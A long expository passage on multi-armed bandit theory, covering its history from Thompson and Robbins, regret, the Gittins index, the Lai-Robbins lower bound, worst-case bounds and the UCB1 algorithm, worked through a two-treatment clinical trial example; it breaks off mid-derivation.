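# Multi-armed bandits: regret bounds, active learning and safe exploration

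## The bandit problem and the idea of regret, 1933 to 1952

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and sees only the reward of that option. Each choice therefore provides both a reward and information, and the option that looks most rewarding now may not be the most informative. Technology companies use algorithms from this field to choose news items, advertisements and prices, and statisticians have used the model for decades to think about medical trials.

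The bandit problem arose in medicine. William R. Thompson, who worked in the pathology department at Yale, wanted to know how to assign patients to two treatments while evidence about which is better is still coming in. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) defended using data, "however meagre", to guide action that cannot wait for more. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace his interest to the cruelty of keeping the allocation of patients fixed even as one drug starts to look better. Thompson proposed assigning patients to each treatment according to the current probability that it is the better one. Theorists worked out the guarantees of this method only around 2012. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, his proposal seems to have been the first adaptive trial design.

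The name came from psychology two decades later. Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying how animals learn, and placed mice at the foot of a T-shaped maze with food at one end or the other. Human subjects instead played a machine with two levers, each of which paid out at random with odds the player did not know. The machine became known as the "two-armed bandit", after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.

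Medicine was slow to adopt the idea. Lattimore and Szepesvári could not cite a clinical trial that had used a bandit algorithm. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, describes fifteen trials whose designs draw partly on bandit problems, but acknowledges that Bayesian trials are still a small minority. Berry has advocated such designs since the 1970s, arguing that a patient in a trial matters as much as one who falls ill after it.

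The problem in its modern form comes from the statistician Herbert Robbins, who presented it in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in November 1951. Until shortly before then, statistical theory had dealt with experiments whose size and composition the experimenter fixed in advance. Abraham Wald's wartime work on sequential analysis had removed the need to fix the sample size, so that an experiment could stop early. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) went on to ask which population to sample at each step. His experimenter has two coins of unknown bias, or two varieties of seed, or two treatments, and wants the largest possible expected total from n observations. The experimenter only has to decide how to draw the sample, with no hypothesis to test or difference to estimate at the end.

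### Arms, gaps and regret

Slivkins (2019) describes the standard textbook model in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. A learner has K options, called arms, and plays one in each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Each arm a has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, unknown to the learner, and each play of the arm yields an independent draw from that distribution. The mean reward of arm a is μ_a, and the largest of these means is μ*. The gap of arm a is Δ_a = μ* − μ_a, which is zero for the best arm.

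Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients and treatment B cures 80%. Patients arrive one at a time, 10,000 in all, and the doctor learns each patient's outcome before the next arrives. If a cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, the gap of B is 0.1 and the horizon is 10,000. A doctor who knew the two rates would give everyone A and cure 9,000 patients on average.

Regret is the expected shortfall from that figure:

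R_T = T μ* − E[total reward over T rounds].

Robbins worked with the same quantity, divided by the number of tosses, and described it as a loss due to ignorance of the true state of affairs. The word "regret" does not appear in his paper.

A short calculation puts the formula into its most useful form. Let n_a be the number of rounds in which the learner plays arm a. Each of those rounds brings μ_a on average, so the expected total reward is the sum over arms of μ_a E[n_a]. The learner plays exactly one arm per round, so the n_a add up to T, and T μ* is the sum over arms of μ* E[n_a]. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

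R_T = Σ_a Δ_a E[n_a].

Most analyses of bandit rules, including the proofs in Ren and Zhang's *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), start from this identity because it lets them bound a rule's regret by bounding how often the rule plays each inferior arm. In the example, regret is one tenth of the expected number of patients who receive B, so a conventional trial that splits all 10,000 patients evenly has a regret of 500 cures. With more treatments, an even split gives a larger share of patients an inferior one. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* points out that in a trial with K arms, a fraction (K−1)/K of patients on average miss the most effective treatment.

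### The comparator

Regret is a difference between two strategies, the learner's and a comparator's, and its meaning depends on the choice of comparator. In *Should Have Known Better*, a post that accompanies his graduate seminar, Ben Recht writes that the idea confuses his students every time and that he finds the set-up confusing himself. He describes the comparator as a player who knows something the learner doesn't but has a restricted set of strategies, while the learner can choose any strategy.

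Recht's example is a guessing game. An opponent writes down a sequence of reds and blues in advance, and the player guesses each colour before it is revealed. Over 100 rounds, a player who guesses at random gets about 50 right. A comparator that has read the whole sequence and can answer differently each round gets all 100 right, so the player's regret is about 50, and no strategy will reduce it. If the comparator has read the sequence but must name a single colour for all 100 rounds, and there are as many reds as blues, it also scores 50, and the same random guessing has about zero regret. Recht is not sure that the second comparison is interesting, and he warns that people who advertise calibrated forecasts often rely on this sort of comparison, which their audience probably does not care about.

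He thinks regret is a sensible measure for the bandit with fixed reward distributions. The comparator knows the mean rewards but must play one arm throughout. This restriction does not reduce the comparator's expected reward, because a player who knew only the means could do no better than to play the best arm every time. The comparator cannot foresee individual draws, however. If a patient's responses to A and B are independent, 98% of patients would recover on at least one of the two, and a doctor who could foresee each patient's responses would cure 9,800. Regret rightly excludes those extra 800 cures, since they could not be achieved by learning about averages.

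Regret measures only part of a rule's performance. If both treatments cured one patient in ten, every rule would have zero regret, even though nine patients in ten would stay ill. Because regret is an average over a trial's possible outcomes, it does not distinguish a consistently mediocre rule from one that usually does well but occasionally fails badly. It also does not measure whether the trial shows which treatment is better, or with how much certainty. The model itself assumes that a choice does not change later options or rewards, so a learner can recover from every error.

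### The trouble with following the leader

The obvious rule, which is to try each treatment once and then always give the one with the better record so far, can settle permanently on the worse treatment. Suppose the first patient on A does not recover and the first patient on B does, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. A's average is now zero, and B's will always be above zero because it includes one success. The doctor therefore never gives A again and loses an average of 0.1 cures per patient, or about 1,000 over the whole horizon of 10,000 patients. This possibility alone makes the expected regret at least 80 for 10,000 patients and at least 8,000 for a million. When regret grows in proportion to T like this, the learner keeps losing cures at a steady average rate, however many patients it treats. A rule should at least have sublinear regret, meaning that R_T / T tends to zero.

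A doctor who overrates a treatment keeps using it, and the new results bring its average down, but if the doctor underrates it, they stop using it and never get the results that would correct the error.

Berry gives a small example of what an extra observation is worth. There are four patients and two treatments, and every success rate between 0 and 1 is initially equally plausible for each treatment. Treatment 1 cures the first patient but not the second, so its expected success rate is one half, the same as that of the untried treatment 2. The third patient has the same chance of a cure with either treatment, but the choice affects the fourth patient, whose chance is 58% if the third gets treatment 2 and 55% if the third gets treatment 1. The untried treatment is the better choice because its result changes the doctor's beliefs more.

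Robbins looked at two remedies. The first is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. If the coins pay a dollar for each head, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run, compared with always tossing the better coin. The worst case is when one coin never lands heads and the other does about 59% of the time. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose an average of 50 cents per toss. With the two treatments, a doctor who follows the rule switches from A after one patient in ten and from B after one in five, so two thirds of patients get A and the regret is about 333. That is better than 500, but the regret still grows linearly with the number of patients because the rule uses only the last outcome.

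The other remedy modifies follow-the-leader. Robbins reserves two sparse sets of rounds in advance, one for each arm, in which the experimenter must play that arm whatever the results so far. In every other round the experimenter plays the arm with the higher average. For example, the forced rounds could be the perfect squares for A and the numbers one above a square for B. Over 10,000 patients, this forces B only 99 times and loses about 10 cures. Because the forced rounds never run out, both averages converge to the true means by the law of large numbers, and from some point on the arm with the higher average is the better one. The forced rounds also take up a shrinking fraction of all rounds, so the loss they cause, averaged over all rounds, tends to zero. The overall loss per round therefore tends to zero for any two populations that have means. According to Lai and Siegmund's *Herbert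 Robbins* (2018), control engineers later adopted the scheme as a prototype, under the name "certainty equivalence control with forcing".

Robbins proved a result about the limit as the number of patients, T, goes to infinity. Regret of T / log T and regret of log T would both satisfy it, although for 10,000 patients the first is over a hundred times the second.

### Confidence intervals

To put a number on regret at a finite horizon, one has to know how far an average can stray from the true mean after a given number of observations. The standard tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For N independent observations between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and any r > 0,

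P(|average − μ| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nr²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for r gives r = √(ln 40 / 2N), which is 0.136 for N = 100. The interval within 0.136 of the average then contains the true mean with probability at least 95%. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data. The intervals for A and B can be expected to stop overlapping only when each has a radius under 0.05, which takes about 740 patients on each treatment.

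The inequality holds for every distribution on the unit interval, so its intervals can be wider than a particular distribution requires. For a success rate of 0.9 and 100 patients, the usual normal approximation gives a narrower interval of plus or minus 0.059. Proofs about bandits often use even wider intervals than Hoeffding's. Slivkins uses the radius √(2 ln T / N), for which Hoeffding's bound on the failure probability is 2/T⁴, so failures add almost nothing to the regret.

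N must not depend on the results, a condition that is easy to overlook. Robbins devoted the last part of his lecture to what happens when it does. Suppose an experimenter tests a true null hypothesis after every observation, using a threshold that a sample of fixed size would cross one time in a thousand, and stops at the first crossing. The test statistic is certain to cross that threshold eventually. The same difficulty arises when a bandit rule uses past rewards to choose its next arm, so analyzing such a rule takes more care than analyzing one that fixes the number of trials beforehand and avoids the problem.

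### Explore, then commit

The simplest such rule is explore-then-commit. The doctor gives each of the two treatments to m patients, then gives whichever cured more to the remaining 10,000 − 2m patients.

In the trial phase m patients receive B, which costs 0.1m cures. After that the doctor loses nothing if the choice is right and 0.1 per patient if it is wrong. It can be wrong only if B has at least as many cures as A, whereas on average A leads by 0.1m. There are 2m independent outcomes, each between 0 and 1, and the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the lead falls short of its average by that much: it is at most exp(−2(0.1m)² / 2m), which is exp(−0.01m). Altogether

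R_T ≤ 0.1m + (10,000 − 2m) × 0.1 × exp(−0.01m).

With m = 100, the trial loses 10 cures and the risk of a wrong choice adds at most 360, for a total of about 370. With m = 500, the two parts are 50 and 6, about 56 in all. For larger m, most of the loss comes from the trial itself, and the total is 100 at m = 1,000. These totals are upper bounds, and they are very loose when m is small. For m = 100, the normal approximation puts the chance of a wrong choice near 2%, compared with the 37% bound from Hoeffding's inequality, and the actual regret is a little over 30.

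The calculation used the gap of 0.1, but the doctor does not know the gap. For a general gap Δ the exponent is −mΔ², so a trial length that suits one pair of treatments can be badly wrong for another. The following figures come from the same bound, with 10,000 patients and different values of Δ.

| Gap | Trial length per arm that minimises the bound | Bound at that length | Bound at m = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
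| 0.4 | 46 | 21 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 453 | 55 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 3,130 | 84 | 157 |

If treatment B is much worse than A, a trial with 500 patients per arm continues to harm patients long after the difference is clear. The same trial provides very little evidence about which treatment is better if their effects are similar.

The doctor can set m knowing only the horizon T. Slivkins argues that if every average lies within its confidence radius, the doctor can commit to the wrong arm only when its gap is at most two radii, and a gap that small adds little regret per patient. Balancing the regret from the trial against the worst regret from a wrong choice gives an m of the order of T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3), and a total regret of the same order whatever the gap. This worst-case bound holds for every problem in the class. For 10,000 patients the formula gives about 970 per arm. With a gap of 0.1 the regret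 is then about 97, compared with 55 for a doctor who knew the gap and tuned m to it.

That version still requires knowing the horizon in advance, but epsilon-greedy, a close relative of Robbins's forced trials, does not. In round t the learner picks an arm at random with a probability that shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3), and otherwise plays the leader. The same bound holds at every t. In both rules the amount of exploration does not depend on the results, so the doctor keeps trying a plainly inferior drug as often as a close rival. Robbins had already raised a sharper question in 1952, writing only that it "would be interesting to know" the smallest loss that some rule can guarantee against every pair of coins for a given number of tosses, and which rule achieves it.

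## How much regret no rule can avoid, 1979 to 2002

According to Ren and Zhang, much of the research on bandits from 1960 to 1980 was about finding the best rule in a Bayesian sense. A Bayesian doctor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible cure rates, and updates it after every patient. The best rule has the highest expected number of cures, averaged over both the prior and the patients' outcomes.

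In principle, dynamic programming finds this rule. The doctor works out the best choice for the last patient under every possible record of earlier results, then moves back one patient at a time. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces this solution to Richard Bellman in 1956 and notes that it is intractable in most cases. With two treatments, a record consists of four counts, the cures and failures on each. For 10,000 patients, there are about 400 trillion possible records with two treatments and about 4 × 10^61 with ten.

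### The Gittins index

In *Bandit Processes and Dynamic Allocation Indices*, Gittins (1979) showed how to reduce some of these problems to calculating one number for each arm, the Gittins index. The index depends only on the arm's own record, and the optimal rule is to play the arm with the highest index in every round. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor* (2021) dates the result to a 1974 paper by Gittins and Jones and notes that it is not obvious that any rule of this form could be optimal.

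Suppose the doctor earns 1 for each cure, pays a fixed charge for each patient who gets a certain treatment, and may stop using it at any time. The treatment's index is the highest charge at which it is still worth starting. Take an untried treatment for which every cure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, with two patients left. The first patient has an even chance of a cure. After a cure, the expected rate rises to 2/3 and the doctor treats the second patient. After a failure, it drops to 1/3 and the doctor stops. The doctor expects 5/6 of a cure from an average of 1.5 patients, and so breaks even at a charge of 0.556. The other treatment in Berry's example, with one cure and one failure, has an index of 0.533, so a doctor using the index would choose the untried treatment, which Berry's calculation also favoured.

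Gittins's theorem needs two conditions. The arms must be independent, because if a result on one arm carried information about another, an arm's own record would not be enough to value it. The horizon must also be infinite, with geometric discounting, meaning that a reward t rounds from now counts β^t times as much as one today, for some β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, a cure 69 patients from now counts half as much as one today. Geometric discounting weights the future the same way from every round, so an arm keeps its index while nobody plays it. With a fixed number of patients, the time left to use new information shrinks every round, and so does the value of trying each arm. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, stresses that the index rule is optimal in full generality only for geometric discounting, and gives a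 counterexample with a finite horizon.

Discounting also allows the same permanent mistake as follow-the-leader, though less often. After a few early failures on A, the doctor may give B to every later patient. The loss is small by the discounted measure, since distant patients hardly count, but the mistake makes the expected regret over T rounds grow in proportion to T.

Bayesian optimality is also defined by an average over the prior, so it does not directly limit the loss for any particular pair of cure rates. Lattimore proved only in 2015 that a finite-horizon version of the index rule, for normally distributed rewards, has regret of the order of log T on every problem. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) compares index-type designs with fixed randomisation and finds that the index-type designs put more patients on the better treatment but have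 severely limited statistical power.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Lai and Robbins took up regret without a prior. Their answer depends on how quickly data can distinguish two distributions, and the measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For distributions p and q over a finite set of outcomes,

KL(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

When the outcomes are only cure and failure, with cure rates p and q, this becomes

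KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The logarithm compares how probable an outcome is under each distribution, and the divergence is the average of that comparison when p is the true distribution. Suppose B cures 80% of patients and a colleague suspects it cures 90%. Each cure slightly supports the colleague's estimate and contributes ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, while each failure counts more heavily against it and contributes ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. With four cures for every failure, the average is 0.0444 per patient. These contributions add up over independent patients, so the results are typically about 85 times as probable at a rate of 0.8 as at 0.9 after 100 patients, and about 10,000 times as probable after 207.

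As Slivkins explains, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but it is not a distance in the ordinary sense because the order matters. KL(0.9, 0.8) is 0.0367, while KL(0.8, 0.9) is 0.0444. The divergence also depends on the success rates themselves, not just the gap between them. KL(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204, less than half of KL(0.8, 0.9), because the results of a treatment that works half the time vary more from patient to patient.

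### The Lai-Robbins theorem

A doctor who always gives A has no regret when A is the better treatment. A lower bound on regret for each problem therefore has to exclude rules that do well on some problems only by ignoring others. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, required that a rule's regret grow more slowly than any power of T on every problem, so that R_T / T^p tends to zero for every p > 0. Later authors call such a rule consistent, although Lai and Robbins used that word for the weaker property that the average reward per round tends to the best mean. Robbins's rule with forced trials has the weaker property. But with forced trials at the perfect squares, it gives about √T patients the inferior treatment, so it is not consistent in the later sense.

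For any consistent rule, and any problem whose arms do not all have the same mean,

lim inf R_T / ln T ≥ Σ Δ_a / KL(μ_a, μ*) as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The bound follows from a statement about each inferior arm separately: a consistent rule must play arm a at least about ln T / KL(μ_a, μ*) times. Lai and Robbins proved this for distributions with a single unknown parameter, including the normal with known variance, the Poisson and the Bernoulli, which is the case of cures and failures. They also constructed a rule that attains the limit.

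The proof uses a change of measure, which means calculating the probability of the same event in two worlds. In the actual world A cures 90% of patients and B cures 80%, while in a hypothetical world A still cures 90% but B cures 91%. A consistent rule has to do well in both, and only the patients who receive B provide evidence about which world the doctor is in.

Undersampling is the event that the doctor gives B to fewer than 80% of ln T / KL(0.8, 0.91) patients, so nearly all T patients get A. In the rival world B is the better treatment, so a consistent rule gives A to fewer than T^0.05 patients on average once T is large enough. The probability of undersampling in that world can therefore be at most about T^0.05 / T, or T^(−0.95), since a higher probability would push the average number of patients on A above T^0.05.

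The next step carries this probability over to the actual world. It uses the ratio of the probability of a complete record of treatments and outcomes in the actual world to its probability in the rival one. This ratio depends only on the results for B, because A has the same cure rate in both worlds and the rule makes the same choices after the same record. When B's true rate is 0.8, each patient on B adds on average KL(0.8, 0.91) to the logarithm of the ratio. With so few patients on B, the law of large numbers makes it almost certain that the logarithm stays below 0.9 ln T. The record is then at most T^0.9 times as probable in the actual world as in the rival one.

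Apart from a vanishing remainder, the probability of undersampling in the actual world is therefore at most about T^0.9 × T^(−0.95) = T^(−0.05), which tends to zero. The same argument works for any percentage below 100 in place of 80, and for any rival cure rate above 0.9. As the rival rate approaches 0.9, the divergence falls from 0.0566 towards 0.0444, and the number of patients to whom the rule must give B rises towards ln T / KL(0.8, 0.9).

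### What the theorem means for 10,000 patients

For T = 10,000, ln T is 9.21, and dividing by 0.0444 gives about 207 patients on B. The regret is therefore about 21, compared with 500 for an even split and a little over 30 for explore-then-commit with 100 patients per arm. With a million patients, the formula gives 311 patients on B and a regret of 31, so multiplying the number of patients by 100 adds only ten lost cures.

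The figure of 21 is a guide to how regret grows, and a rule can do better at this horizon. In the proof, the probability of undersampling is of the order of T^(−0.05), which is still 0.63 for 10,000 patients, so the argument rules out almost nothing until T is enormous.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a shorter proof with an inequality that holds at every horizon. Let n_B be the number of patients on B, and write E for averages in the actual world and E′ for averages in the rival world. Then

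E[n_B] × KL ≥ (1 − E[n_B]/T) ln( T / (T − E′[n_B]) ) − ln 2,

where KL is the divergence between B's cure rates in the two worlds. The left side is the total information the doctor gathers about B. The right side grows with the share of patients who get B in the rival world. Suppose that B cures 92% in the rival world, and that the rule gives A to at most 1,000 of the 10,000 patients there, losing at most 20 cures. The inequality then requires at least 22 patients on B in the actual world, at a cost of about two cures. That is a true lower bound for this horizon, though a much smaller number than 207.

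Garivier and colleagues also simulated Thompson's rule on six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%. Regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed far below the Lai-Robbins curve until T was extremely large. They distinguish an initial phase in which the learner plays all arms about equally, a transition in which differences begin to show, and a final logarithmic phase in which new data only confirm which arm is best. They warn that learners may not reach the final phase in applications, especially with many arms.

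Small gaps make the problem more obvious. In the following table A cures 90%, there are 10,000 patients, and B's cure rate varies.

| Cure rate of B | Gap | Patients on B by the formula | Regret by the formula | Regret if everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 18 | 7 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 207 | 21 | 1,000 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 | 4,381 | 88 | 200 |
| 0.899 | 0.001 | 1.66 million | 1,663 | 10 |

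With a gap of 0.02, explore-then-commit guarantees a regret of at most 84 if the doctor knows the gap, which is below the formula's 88. With a gap of 0.001, the formula requires more patients than the trial has. The doctor cannot learn which treatment is better, but loses little by choosing the worse one. Garivier and colleagues prove that any rule that always gives the better treatment to at least half the patients must give the worse treatment to at least a quarter of the patients in this trial, so its regret is between 2.5 and 10.

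### The worst case

The Lai-Robbins bound is instance-dependent, which means it depends on the particular arms and their gaps. A doctor who knows nothing about the gap may prefer a worst-case bound, which covers every problem in a class. The worst case is a gap large enough to matter but too small to detect in the time available.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that for every rule, every horizon T and every number of arms K ≥ 2, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

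(1/20) min{ √(KT), T }.

Most of their paper lets an adversary choose the rewards arbitrarily, but this result uses only coin flips with fixed odds. Every arm is a fair coin except one, chosen at random, which succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε. They set ε to a quarter of √(K/T), or to 1/4 if there are fewer rounds (T) than arms (K).

If all the coins were fair, a learner would play the average arm T/K times. The divergence between a fair coin and one with rate 1/2 + ε is about 2ε², so T/K plays of an arm provide about 2ε²T/K units of information on whether it is the good one. With the chosen ε this is 1/8, however large T is. That is only enough to change the learner's choices slightly, so the learner still plays inferior arms in a constant share of the rounds. The regret is therefore of order εT, or equivalently of order √(KT).

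For two arms and 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.0035. The proof shows that even the best rule plays the good arm at most 7,500 times on average, so it plays the other arm at least 2,500 times and its regret is at least 8.8. With ten arms, ε is 0.0079 and the same calculation gives a regret of at least 51. If the learner could see every arm's reward after each round, the lower bound would grow only as √(T ln K), so a large number of arms would add much less regret than it does when the learner sees one reward at a time.

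Detecting that a coin's rate differs from one half by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses. Finding the best of K arms when it leads the others by a gap of Δ therefore takes about K/Δ² rounds and incurs regret of about K/Δ, which falls as Δ grows because the learner finds the arm sooner. If the gap is too small for the learner to find the best arm within T rounds, the regret is still at most ΔT. The two quantities are equal when Δ is √(K/T), which gives a worst-case regret of about √(KT).

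### Why both bounds are true

Regret that grows like ln T is compatible with a lower bound that grows like √T. For two arms and a million rounds, the worst-case bound is about 71, while the Lai-Robbins formula gives 31 for the two treatments. Auer and colleagues explain that the difference lies in the order in which one chooses the problem and the horizon. In the Lai-Robbins theorem, the cure rates stay fixed while T goes to infinity, so any gap, however small, eventually becomes easy to detect. In the worst-case theorem, one picks T first and then a problem that is hard for that T. The hard problem has a smaller gap at a longer horizon, so no single pair of treatments forces regret of order √T at every horizon.

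Slivkins gives a simpler, weaker form of the Lai-Robbins bound in which each inferior arm contributes μ*(1 − μ*) ln T / Δ_a, so halving the gaps doubles the bound. If all the gaps are about √(K/T) and the best mean is not close to 0 or 1, the sum is of order √(KT) ln T, which differs from the worst-case rate only by the logarithm. For smaller gaps, the logarithmic phase has not begun by time T, and the formula no longer describes the regret.

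Robbins asked in 1952 for the smallest loss that a rule can guarantee against every pair of coins. The worst-case theorem answers most of that question, because later rules attain its rate of √T up to a constant factor. Explore-then-commit guarantees only about T^(2/3), which is the best possible worst-case rate for any rule that fixes its exploration in advance and learns nothing from later rounds (Slivkins sets the proof as an exercise). For 10,000 patients, T^(2/3) is 464 and √T is 100. To reach the lower rate, the doctor has to use the results to decide how long to keep trying each treatment.

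## Upper confidence bounds, 1985 to 2026

Lai and Robbins proved their lower bound in a 1985 paper that also gives a rule for deciding, from the results so far, how long to keep trying each arm. The leader is the arm with the highest average among those that have had at least a fixed share of the rounds. The learner considers the arms in rotation and plays the one whose turn it is only if that arm's upper confidence bound, the highest mean still plausible given the data, is at least as high as the leader's average. Otherwise the learner plays the leader. An arm's upper bound rises slowly while it goes unplayed, so the arm eventually gets another try.

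Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, did away with the leader and the rotation. Each arm gets an index based on an upper confidence bound, and the learner always plays the arm with the highest index. For an arm with average x after n plays, the index is the highest success rate q for which

n × KL(x, q) ≤ g(T/n),

where g is a function that grows like the logarithm. Suppose B has cured 80 of its first 100 patients in a trial of 10,000. If g is the logarithm itself, the right side is ln 100, or 4.6, and B's index is 0.90. Lai proved that rules of this type are asymptotically optimal from both the Bayesian and the frequentist point of view.

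Lai's index requires the learner to know the horizon and the family of reward distributions. Agrawal (1995), in *Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret*, constructed indices that use an arm's rewards only through their average, which makes them much easier to compute. Ren and Zhang describe much of the later work in machine learning as variations on Lai's index, and regret that the early papers in that field did not cite him.

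### UCB1

The best-known rule of this kind is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, derived from Agrawal's. The learner plays each arm once and from then on plays the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has played that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the arm accumulates plays and grows slowly while the learner plays other arms. The rule needs to know neither the gaps nor the horizon, and it works for any rewards between 0 and 1.

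Upper confidence bound algorithms are based on optimism. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) describes an optimistic learner as one that acts as if every arm's mean were the highest value compatible with the observations. An arm's exploration bonus keeps growing while the arm is not played, so the learner does not permanently abandon an arm whose mean it has underestimated, whereas follow-the-leader can.

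Suppose treatment A fails its first patient and treatment B cures its first, which is the unlucky start that ruins follow-the-leader, and that B then cures every other patient who receives it.

| Patients so far | B's record | Index of A | Index of B | Next patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 1.18 | 2.18 | B |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 1.48 | 2.05 | B |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 1.67 | 1.96 | B |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 1.79 | 1.90 | B |
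| 6 | 5 of 5 | 1.89 | 1.85 | A |

The seventh patient gets A, even though A has failed its only patient and B has cured all five of its patients. If the seventh patient recovers, A's index is 1.895 and B's is 1.882, so the eighth patient also gets A. All these indices are above 1, although no treatment can cure more than 100% of patients. The bonus is much larger than the data justify, which makes the rule perform worse later.

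### The UCB1 theorem and its proof

Auer and colleagues proved that for every number of arms, every horizon T and all reward distributions on the unit interval,

R_T ≤ 8 Σ (ln T / Δ_a) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_a,

where both sums run over the inferior arms. Unlike the Lai-Robbins theorem, this holds at every finite T.

Let A be the best arm and B any inferior arm, with gap Δ. After t rounds, write x_A and x_B for their averages, n_A and n_B for their numbers of plays, and c_A and c_B for their bonuses, so that c_B = √(2 ln t / n_B). If the learner now plays B, at least one of three things must be true:

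- A's average is too low by at least its bonus: x_A ≤ μ_A − c_A.
- B's average is too high by at least its bonus: x_B ≥ μ_B + c_B.
- B has had too few plays to reveal the gap: Δ < 2c_B.

To see why, suppose all three are false. Then A's index, x_A + c_A, is above μ_A, which equals μ_B + Δ and so is at least μ_B + 2c_B. B's index, x_B + c_B, is below μ_B + 2c_B. A therefore has the higher index, and the learner does not play B.

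The condition Δ < 2c_B is equivalent to n_B < 8 ln t / Δ². Once arm B has been played 8 ln T / Δ² times, this condition cannot hold for the rest of the horizon. After that, B can be played only if at least one of the two arms' average rewards differs from its true mean by at least that arm's bonus.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how unlikely that is. For a fixed number of plays n, the probability that an average misses its mean in a given direction by √(2 ln t / n) or more is at most exp(−2n × 2 ln t / n) = t⁻⁴. Because n_A and n_B depend on earlier results, the proof allows for every possible pair of values. There are at most t² pairs, and for each pair the probability of at least one of the two failures is at most 2t⁻⁴, so the total for round t is at most 2/t². Summing over all rounds gives at most 2 × π²/6 = π²/3, or about 3.3.

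The expected number of plays of B is therefore at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3, where the 1 comes from rounding the threshold up to a whole number. Multiplying by Δ and summing over the inferior arms gives the theorem. The bonus has to be wide enough that the failure probability, multiplied by t², still has a finite sum over all rounds.

### The bound and the actual regret

For the two treatments and 10,000 patients, the theorem guarantees a regret of at most 737. The Lai-Robbins formula gives 21, and the worst possible loss, from always giving B, is 1,000. For fewer than about 7,100 patients, the guarantee exceeds the worst possible loss, so it is uninformative. It becomes useful at longer horizons because it grows only with the logarithm of T. For a million patients, it is just over 1,105, compared with a worst possible loss of 100,000. With that many patients, the version of explore-then-commit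 that knows only the horizon would use about 24,000 patients per arm for its trial and lose 2,400 cures.

Part of the difference between 737 and 21 comes from the proof. It allows for B's average being too high by a full bonus throughout the trial, so it counts plays of B until twice the bonus is smaller than the gap. In fact, after a thousand patients B's average is close to 0.8, and the learner mostly stops choosing B once a single bonus is smaller than the gap. Because the bonus can be twice as large, the number of plays falls by a factor of four, from 8 ln T / Δ² to 2 ln T / Δ². Ren and Zhang cite a 2010 result by Sébastien Bubeck that confirms this smaller constant.

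Even that is too high for 10,000 patients. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a formula for what the rule really does. They compare it with an imaginary version without noise, in which the learner always plays the arm with the highest index, and each play lowers that arm's index a little. The indices therefore stay level with one another. At the end of the trial,

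0.9 + √(2 ln T / n_A) = 0.8 + √(2 ln T / n_B), with n_A + n_B = T.

For 10,000 patients, the solution is about 9,123 patients on A and 877 on B, with both indices at 0.945. B gets fewer than 2 ln T / Δ² patients because its index has to exceed A's index, which still includes a bonus, rather than A's true rate of 0.9. The regret is about 88. Han and colleagues proved that the formula is accurate for normally distributed rewards, so it is an estimate for cures and failures. In their simulations with two arms, 3,000 rounds and normal rewards, the average regret followed the formula closely for gaps from 0.01 to 0.25, while the Lai-Robbins curve fitted only the large gaps.

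The rest of the difference comes from the rule. A bonus half as wide, √(ln t / 2n), would still control the errors in the long run and would cut the number of plays by another factor of four. The remaining factor of about two comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which treats every arm as if its results varied as much as a fair coin's.

| 10,000 patients, gap 0.1 | Patients on B | Regret |
|---|---|---|
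| UCB1 theorem | 7,373 | 737 |
| UCB1, sharper long-run constant | 1,842 | 184 |
| UCB1, estimate for this horizon | 877 | 88 |
| Bonus half as wide, long-run constant | 461 | 46 |
| Lai-Robbins formula | 207 | 21 |

### The worst case for UCB1

The theorem's bound grows without limit as the gaps shrink, but a small gap also costs little per round. Choose a threshold δ. All plays of arms with gaps below δ cost at most δT together. Each arm with a larger gap costs at most 8 ln T / δ, plus a constant of at most 4.3. The total is therefore at most

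δT + 8K ln T / δ + 4.3K.

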